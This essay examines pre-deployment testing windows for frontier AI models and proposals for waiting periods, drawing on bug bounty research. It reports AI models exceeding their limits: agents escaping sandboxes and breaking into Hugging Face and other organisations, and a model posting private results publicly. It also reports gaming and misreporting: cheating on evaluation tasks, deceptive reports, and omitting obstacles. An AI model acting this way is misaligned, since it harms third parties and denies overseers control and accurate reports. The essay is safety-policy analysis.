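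Time also matters in Nielsen's advice. He later recommended that a team with enough money for fifteen users run three rounds of five and improve the design between rounds. The second round can then check the fixes and reveal problems that the original faults had hidden, which a single round of fifteen users cannot do, however different the users are.

Evaluators also differ in which problems they find. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed studies in which several evaluators assessed the same system by the same method. The evaluators' lists of problems differed substantially, even when they watched recordings of the same test sessions. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed this largely to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem.

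The evaluator effect supports using several judges, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that evaluators bring different hypotheses. Two evaluators may notice the same hesitation and disagree about whether it is a problem. A third evaluator would then lengthen the list of problems without revealing anything the first two had not seen. Clearer criteria would remove some of these differences with much less effort.

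### Evidence for time and against numbers

Some bugs become easier to find as testers learn a system. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Sandy Clark and colleagues (2010) reported that the time from a widely used software product's release to its first reported vulnerability was typically longer than the time from the first to the second, a pattern they called the "honeymoon effect". One would expect the opposite if the easiest bugs were simply found first. They concluded that attackers first need time to become familiar with the code.

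The delay may also occur because new products have few users and attract few attackers, in which case part of the honeymoon comes from a lack of people. Most bounty programmes have no such delay, perhaps because the software has often been in use for years and researchers already know its common weaknesses.

HackerOne also argues that familiarity with a programme helps researchers find bugs. According to its own undated figures, an average programme has 16 researchers a month, six of whom have taken part before. These repeat participants submit most of the reports that companies resolve and earn an even larger share of the money. The average payment also tends to rise as a researcher submits more valid reports to the same programme. However, HackerOne has a commercial interest in keeping researchers active, and the people who return are likely to be those who did well the first time. The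 figures therefore do not prove that experience with a programme makes a researcher better at finding its bugs.

Maillart and colleagues recommend that programmes put their effort into recruiting new researchers rather than keeping successful ones. This is partly compatible with the recommendation to keep experienced researchers, because someone who knows the software may find fewer but more valuable bugs, while newcomers find bugs that the experienced researcher would never have looked for. A programme with money for both would keep some of its best researchers and replace the others more often.

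The standard counterexample to Raymond's law is Heartbleed, a vulnerability that could expose passwords and encryption keys. It was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library on which much of the web relied. Anybody could read the code, but the flaw had been in released versions for about two years when it became public in April 2014. Few people had examined the code carefully, because OpenSSL had little money for reviewers and most people who depended on it never looked at the source.

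Heartbleed is also weak evidence for waiting. The flaw remained publicly unknown through two years of ordinary use. A Google engineer and the security company Codenomicon then found it independently at about the same time, both while doing security work that happened to cover that part of the code. As with the reversal curse, these nearly simultaneous discoveries don't show whether more people would have found the flaw much earlier.

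*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, 2009) found that files in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were more likely to contain vulnerabilities if many developers had changed them. This is not direct evidence against adding testers, because these developers were changing the code, and each change can introduce a mistake or break something a colleague's code depends on. Testers who only run or read the code cannot add faults to it. The files that many developers changed may also have been the largest or most complicated, and so more prone to faults however many people worked on them. For AI models, the finding is more relevant to having many teams retrain one model than to having many teams test it.

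### From software bugs to model failures

Testing an unreleased AI model is in some ways like running a private bounty programme, because a small group of invited people with strong records does most of the work. Bugcrowd's data suggest that adding people to such a group can reveal faults it has missed, especially once the group has been working for some time. If testers of AI models behaved like bounty researchers, about a month of testing would cover most of the initial surge. This is only a rough guide, because bounty researchers choose when to take part and divide their time between programmes.

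The benefits of familiarity may carry over less well to AI models. A browser keeps much of its code for years, but a developer may replace a model within months. Some of what testers learn about one model will help them with the next, particularly if the developer trained both in similar ways. But if testers need a year with a particular model to find a failure, the model may be out of use before they find it.

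Failures are also harder to count in AI models than in software. A software bug is usually a definite mistake in particular lines of code, so a company can check whether two reports describe the same one. A model's failure is often a tendency that appears in only some answers. Two testers with different examples may have found one failure or two, and they may disagree about whether the behaviour is a failure. Duplicate rates and estimates of what remains undiscovered therefore depend on how the developer groups the reports. Something like the evaluator effect is likely to be stronger for AI models than for software vulnerabilities, where a tester can often prove that a vulnerability is real by showing that an attack works.

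The most important difference is that bounty researchers mostly look for known types of weakness, for which companies have published rules and prices. They still need ingenuity to find a particular case, but they know roughly what a valid discovery looks like. A tester who might have discovered the reversal curse in 2021 had no such category to search and no reason to expect payment for asking a model about celebrities' parents. The bounty studies are therefore good evidence that different people find different examples of recognised faults, but much weaker evidence that a larger group would sooner think of a kind of failure nobody has described.

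## How long models are tested before release and what extra weeks would allow

When a private bounty programme opens to the public, the surge of new reports lasts three or four weeks. Outside testers of an unreleased AI model seldom have that long. Developers and evaluators have disclosed testing periods as short as three working days, and even a longer period may include only a few days of work.

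### Disclosed testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. However, most entries quote the evaluator's own report or the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.

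The table gives a selection and adds two newer models. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. OpenAI made the GPT and o-series models, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | First recruitment to launch |
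| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Testing (OpenAI's figure, then METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
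| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | No dates given | Testing of several checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | 27 days | Announcement of extra testing to first release |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are not comparable with the others. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not state how long they had with the model. Astra's 27 days are counted from 7 August, when the company announced more safety testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said that preparing the release also involved building stronger protections against cyber abuse, so not all of that time was spent looking for failures.

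The time evaluators have access to a model can differ a good deal from the time they spend testing it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red teaming. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release, tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before release. An entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), apparently also about GPT-5, lists the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator as more than two weeks but no more than three.

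METR's and UK AISI's testing periods are all reported without the number of testers, so they can't be converted into investigator-days. OpenAI does say that Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts work on GPT-5 over several weeks. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is hardly independent.

The table does not establish that testing periods are getting shorter. METR had six days with o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time fell from eight days to three working days in about ten weeks, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

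Undisclosed testing windows may also be quite different. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI names UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular among its outside testers. OpenAI calls the time before the model's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet" but doesn't say how many days it lasted. Some models had no significant outside testing window. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access for some time.

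Governments can also cut off testers' access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them. Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 11 October the administration had reportedly withdrawn its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). When a team loses access altogether, its hypotheses are lost too, and extra weeks for the remaining testers may not replace them.

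### What testers leave undone

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint, and Apollo indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

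More staff might have sped this work up somewhat, but experiments usually need several rounds of trial and correction, and each round can't start until the previous one is finished. A second organisation with the same few days would probably have faced the same choice. Apollo had investigators, access and some idea of what it wanted to build, so it mainly lacked time. It did not publish an estimate of how much more time would have been enough.

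A test that finishes on schedule can still underestimate a model's abilities. METR tested o3 with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had relatively little time and expected more effort to raise the scores. A rushed test of dangerous abilities therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, and readers of the result cannot tell by how much.

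Sometimes a model's behavior makes a test result unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at an unusually high rate, and its score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. METR (2026) therefore did not consider the result robust. METR could hardly have known how badly the tasks suited this model before running them, so any redesign would have had to start during the testing period. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report, so evaluators may not publish every complaint about their working conditions.

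SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological knowledge and skills before release, but assessed the model's safeguards only after OpenAI had given it to a limited set of organisations. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on that test refuse over 90%. SecureBio does not say why it waited to test the safeguards. The final versions may not have been ready earlier, in which case extra weeks of testing would have helped only if they came after the safeguards were ready.

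In July 2026, some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and the developer limits how much they can use it. They reach the limit quickly and cannot finish large evaluations in the time available.

A shared daily cap on answers limits what extra investigators can do. Suppose the connection allows 10,000 answers a day and a failure appears in one in 10,000 answers. A group needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which takes three days if nobody else is using the connection. If five groups each run a different test of this size, they need 15 days in total, and a sixth group raises that to 18. Three more days of access would give the sixth group time to run its test, but a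 higher cap could do the same without delaying the release.

The cap matters much less for an idea that takes only a few questions to test, such as the reversal curse. Extra groups on a crowded connection can still contribute such ideas unless someone's large automated test uses up the day's allowance first.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and connections are limited. If he is right, an evaluator who needs another week has little power to demand it.

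### Work that needs weeks

Extra weeks help most with work that more people cannot speed up much. Some of that work can happen before the model exists. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). UK AISI had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

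Zero Energy measures ability and does not look for unintended behaviour, but a realistic test for failures needs much of the same preparation. Zero Energy took five months, far longer than any evaluator's testing time in the table, so testers have to build such tests in advance, for dangers somebody has already thought of. Extending testing before release from one week to four would not allow enough time to build another test like Zero Energy.

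Money can also be the obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Other tests start with something a model has just done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. Within about two months, OpenAI had a working test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A team with only a week for testing might not have finished such a test, even if it had the idea on the first day.

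Finding the cause of a failure may require training a comparison model. Suppose testers suspect that one set of training examples makes a model overstate its success. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before those examples, repeat the training without them and compare the two models. If that stage of training took two weeks, repeating it takes about as long on the same number of chips. With enough chips, the developer can test several suspicions at once. But if the first comparison raises a new suspicion, testing it takes another two weeks. Outsiders who can only send questions to the finished model cannot run these comparisons, even with more time.

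Long tasks also take many hours to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With enough computers, testers can start a hundred runs at once, which helps them look for rare events, but extra computers don't help when each run depends on the result of the previous one. If testers start each 42.6-hour run as soon as the last one ends, they can complete one in three days, four in eight days and fifteen in four weeks. As models get faster, more runs will fit in the same period, unless testers set longer tasks in response.

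Some products let a model keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and some failures appear only after these notes have built up. Testers can often find such failures without waiting. If a problem appears only after forty days of notes, a tester can write forty days of invented notes and load them on the first day. However, real notes may go wrong in ways the tester did not imagine.

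Groups of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks and may pass messages to one another, can do a great deal in a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents. Setting up a realistic shared environment and reading the messages afterwards both take time. More people can split the reading, so a group test that runs for a weekend may need more staff rather than more testing time.

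Developers cannot speed up trials that measure how human users change over time. If a month of daily flattery makes people less willing to check a model's answers, a trial has to run for about a month to show it. Recruiting ten times as many participants makes a small effect easier to measure, but does not make it appear sooner. Developers can use simulated users instead, as OpenAI did in its mental health tests of GPT-6 Astra. Simulation avoids the month-long wait, but its designers have to guess how people would change over that time, and they may leave out a change that nobody has anticipated.

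Developers could add weeks of testing without delaying a release by letting outside testers start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued for testing at that stage because a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Testers can also use an early checkpoint to learn how the model behaves and fix their tools, then repeat the finished tests on the final checkpoint in a day or two.

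The released model may behave differently from an early checkpoint, since later training may remove a failure or introduce one. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol but presented results for the version OpenAI described as the representative launch candidate, and for a variant of it without learned refusals. Six weeks of testing spread over four checkpoints therefore gives less assurance about the final model than six weeks spent on that model alone, though it may produce as many new ideas.

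### The guidance of 20 business days

European guidance sets a longer minimum than most evaluators have had. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet the safety duties of the EU's AI Act. An appendix calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, similarly states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to complete the stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new.

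No testing time in the table reaches the recommended minimum of twenty business days, or four calendar weeks. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Some of the shorter evaluations may still be consistent with AEF-1, which allows an updated version of a familiar model to be treated differently from a new kind of system.

Both documents discuss how long an evaluation takes, but neither passage gives the number of failures found by day 5, day 10 or day 20. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the European working group describe themselves as independent experts who spent nine months leading the drafting. Their experience is a reasonable basis for judging how long testers need to set up, run and correct an evaluation, but it doesn't measure how many failures testers would miss by stopping earlier.

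The time testers need to prepare is by itself a fair reason to set a minimum testing window. If they need five working days to get their tools running, a three-day window is useless to them. A window of eight working days leaves three for testing, while one of 20 leaves 15, so a window two and a half times as long gives five times as much testing time.

The discovery curves give no specific reason to stop at 20 days. In the earlier example of a system with 23 failures in every tenfold range of rates, testers find about 19 more failures between day 3 and day 20, and another seven between day 20 and day 40. Because the returns fall gradually, a developer has to decide when finding another failure no longer justifies another week of delay. These counts exclude failures that none of the testers could think of, however long testing lasts.

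A single number of days also suits some evaluations better than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats realistic timelines as varying with the type of assessment. A set of prepared questions may take an afternoon, while a trial of users' habits could easily take longer than the 20 days. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Reviews of that length do not have to fit between a final checkpoint and a launch. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of its staff's access, could continue them from one model to the next.

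Testers could replace much of this guesswork by recording when they found each failure, who found it and how long that person had been working on the model. After a few releases, developers would know whether the fourth week usually brings new kinds of failure or more examples of the old ones. They could also see whether late discoveries come from testers who started on the first day or from those who have just joined.

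### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own staff can find serious failures before release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model because of internal test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives examples that include continuing without asking permission and turning to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

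The same model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI had seen signs of this before, and in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol it attributed most of an increase in certain unwanted behaviours to that model's greater persistence. By September, OpenAI also had the test it built after the Hugging Face break-in.

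OpenAI's investigators therefore already had good reasons to look for the problem they found, though the public accounts do not establish which test first exposed it. The case is good evidence that internal testing can catch a familiar kind of failure and that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of it. It is much weaker evidence that testing can catch failures nobody at the company has imagined.

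Press accounts credit internal testing and OpenAI's researchers with finding the problems in GPT-6.1, but omit how many people took part, when they started and how soon they saw the first warning signs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it announced the decision on GPT-6.1, but it may have started testing GPT-6.1 well before that release. These accounts are not enough to tell whether a smaller team would have found the same problems, or whether a larger one would have found them in an earlier checkpoint.

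After deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of its deceptive behaviour, keep the underlying base model and use further training to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra performed roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found this remaining fault before release but still released the model.

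## Failures during internal testing and proposals for waiting periods

OpenAI's own tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it. A longer period of internal testing would give staff more time to find such faults while nobody outside has the model. But models can hurt outsiders during testing, as models at OpenAI did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world, but they escaped and broke into a database at Hugging Face, whose site held the answers to the test.

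The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, which investigated it afterwards, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation took part. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to the technical report it published in August.

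A longer test would not have shortened that delay, because the agents had shown the failure by 13 July and nobody at OpenAI had recognised it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

The general idea that an unreleased model could do damage was not new either. METR had warned in January 2025 that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) creates a risk of theft. So unlike the reversal curse, this was a kind of failure people had already imagined, though OpenAI may not have guessed that these agents would get out of this sandbox during this test.

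OpenAI had disclosed another case the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model, known for its results in mathematics, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI reported that the model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. Earlier, less persistent models had given up. The weakness may have been there all along, so a sandbox that has contained several models may not contain the next one.

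Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. Transformer also describes harms that nobody has observed so far, such as an employee misusing a model that lacks safeguards, or a model quietly sabotaging the code that researchers use to build its successor.

More investigators can cause this kind of harm as easily as more days can, because the risk depends on how many dangerous tests they run. Suppose a flaw in a sandbox lets one run in twenty escape. A hundred runs started on the same morning then produce five escapes on average. Starting one run a day is safer only if somebody is watching closely enough to stop the testing after the first escape. If the team takes nine days to notice, as OpenAI did, it will have started nine more runs by then, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of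 those will escape too.

Since the incident, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access and has added barriers around the sandboxes. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of them so that staff can find weaknesses first. These precautions should make a longer period of internal testing safer, but they also limit which failures it can reveal, since a model without live internet access cannot show a failure that depends on it. Testers can build a simulated internet, but they have to guess which features matter.

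### What the later disclosures reveal about time

On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI identified its agents, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic therefore disclosed the earliest incident between 91 and 120 days after it happened, depending on the day in April. This is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice the incident, since it may have known for some time before announcing it.

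The dates suggest that Anthropic's staff could have taken a hypothesis from OpenAI's case and checked it against old records. If so, the evidence had been available for up to four months without anyone looking at it. But the dates also fit a review that was already under way, or a decision to publish something Anthropic had known since the spring. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing when the search began and who suggested it.

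Two more incidents became public later still. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not disclosed whether it told the European Union's AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how one reads a single definition.

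Late reporting affects discovery as well as accountability. Once a company describes how its agents went beyond a test, every other developer knows what to look for in its own records and can search them, perhaps within days and without hiring anybody. If Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, the announcement did more to find failures than three further months of having the records on file.

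### What each waiting period would block

By autumn 2026, several people had proposed a fixed delay between training a model and using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included one in an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He is mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He describes a spectrum from routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, for which companies have long used models, to building a successor without human help, which no model can yet do. He would set the limit with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

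Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argued that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and said Anthropic might lengthen the delay.

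Earlier in November, annawang (2026) proposed a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. For each checkpoint, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. The company could then use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed.

| Proposal | Length and start | What it blocks |
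|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days from the end of training | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first, from the end of training | The same, for every frontier developer |
| annawang's proposed law | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90, from registration with an auditor | All internal use except safety testing |

The two rules differ greatly in the last column. Anthropic's rule would not stop staff from giving the new model ordinary office work during the 14 days, with whatever access to company systems that involves, while annawang's rule would. A model like those that broke into Hugging Face could still do harm under either rule, because both allow testing.

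annawang would let a developer continue training a checkpoint while the clock runs. She considered blocking the next checkpoint as well but rejected the idea, partly because developers would then have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would apply only to model families above a minimum level of ability, and only when one of their checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance if a harmful model is already causing damage and a corrected version could counter it.

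If the waiting period is tied to a model's exact weights, then on a strict reading, a developer that retrains the model to remove a failure found on day 8 has to start a new wait, because the corrected model has new weights. This makes some sense, since retraining can introduce new failures, but it also gives the developer a reason to leave a minor fault unfixed. One variant that annawang mentions would start the wait from an earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the final one. That would reduce the problem, but only if someone could define "sufficiently similar".

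Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is a different kind of delay, because there is no new model to test until training starts. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Because Anthropic added both people and time, we can't tell from this figure which made the difference.

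### Slowing AI research and making time for tests

A waiting period can slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it can give testers time with a model before the company depends on it. Amodei's outline puts speed limits under one principle and testing and auditing under another. For annawang, the purpose of the wait is testing. She expects the period to get longer because more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in a few days, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory.

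A waiting period seems unlikely to slow research much. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped that slower progress might provide "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his proposal with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The exact figures deserve little confidence because they come from a single model of an event that has never happened, but the explanation for the small effect is persuasive.

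In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He regards that as almost nothing compared with abandoning the project.

Other policies might slow research more effectively. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving its models' capabilities. They tentatively judge it as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits. Unlike a lag, a cap does not reserve any days for finding failures in a particular model.

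The same waits look more useful as testing time. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, which is more than some outside evaluators have had before a release but only half of the 20 business days in the European guidance. Sixty days contain about 43 working days. In the earlier example of a system with 23 failures in every tenfold range of discovery rates, extending the test from 14 days to 60 reveals about 15 more failures, and extending it to 90 reveals another four. A longer wait also helps with slow tests. If a failure appears only after two weeks of work on one task, a run that starts on the first day of Anthropic's 14-day wait reaches that point just as the wait ends. Sixty days allow four such runs in a row, with time to learn from each.

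None of this happens automatically. Anthropic's rule forbids a use for 14 days but does not oblige anybody to test the model during them.

### Verification, rivals and repeated tests

Critics doubt that outsiders could tell whether a company had waited. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see when it starts. Outsiders can't verify the 14 days either, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work, and it has not committed to publishing a log of which jobs used the new model.

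There is some outside evidence for the training delay. Anthropic mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Registering each checkpoint with an auditor, as annawang proposes, would add a reliable date. A hash proves which weights the developer registered and when, but not that the computers holding them stood idle, so the auditor would also need to see usage records. An embedded evaluator could examine those if the company grants enough access. The blogger thezvi doubts that it will, because developers have trade secrets to protect.

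Competition is a harder problem, because a company that waits alone may fall behind rivals that do not. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Häggström complains that Anthropic will not adopt the waiting period of 60 to 90 days without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects calls for a full pause, which he says would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

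The result from Gould and Bostock weakens the competitive objection to a short wait. If researchers lose little by working with the previous model, the company loses little by making them do so. The wait would then do little to slow development, but it would provide testing time without setting the company back much. A law that bound every frontier developer would remove more of the disadvantage, although Tech Trenches notes that the overhead would fall more heavily on a small laboratory trying to catch up than on a company that has just raised billions of dollars.

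For overlooked failures, the most important objection to a longer wait is that the same people may spend the extra days repeating tests they already know. In the earlier example, where only one investigator in ten could form the right hypothesis, ten investigators have a 54% chance of finding the failure in 14 days. Extending the wait to 60 days raises their chance to 65%, which is close to the most they could achieve. Twenty investigators have a 79% chance in 14 days and use less than half as many investigator-days as ten investigators working for 60 days.

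According to AdamYedidia's summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested starting the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public, which would bring in new testers. He thinks that letting a model help build its successor is more dangerous than selling access to it, so a company should take the smaller risk first. Increasing the number of testers is not his reason. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models in their own research.

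Either rule would let anybody use the model on days when only invited testers would otherwise have access. But a dangerous failure would then reach the public first. Patel answers that a company that isn't confident enough to release a model should certainly not use it to build the next one. That is a good reason to withhold the model from research, but it does not help anyone find the failure while the model stays inside the company.

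Delaying only the public release extends the stage with the fewest independent investigators, while the developer's staff go on using the model and building on it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

### Testing during training

Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposed law both start the waiting period when training ends, and Patel's version starts it even later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outside testing to begin during training, when a model with harmful aims could already do damage. Testing that starts after training can't prevent that damage. Axios quotes him as saying that release to outsiders "is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

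The July incident supports Hobbhahn's claim about timing, since one of the models involved had not been released. It does not show that the agents had lasting harmful aims, but his conclusion does not depend on that, because a model that breaks into another company's systems to do well on a test causes the same damage whether or not it has such aims.

Early testing can also make a failure easier to explain. Suppose a developer has saved 17 checkpoints, and a failure is absent from the first and present in the last. Testers can try the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After four tests, they will know which two consecutive checkpoints the failure appeared between, provided it persists once it appears. The developer can then look at what the model was learning at that point, before training it for months more.

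But even an early test runs a model before anyone knows how it behaves. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but none solves the problem of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container. Early checkpoints may also lack the persistence or skill that makes a later version dangerous, as OpenAI's experience with its sandbox suggests. METR therefore advised in January 2025 that developers combine earlier tests with forecasts of a model's abilities made before training begins, so that they can have the necessary security in place.

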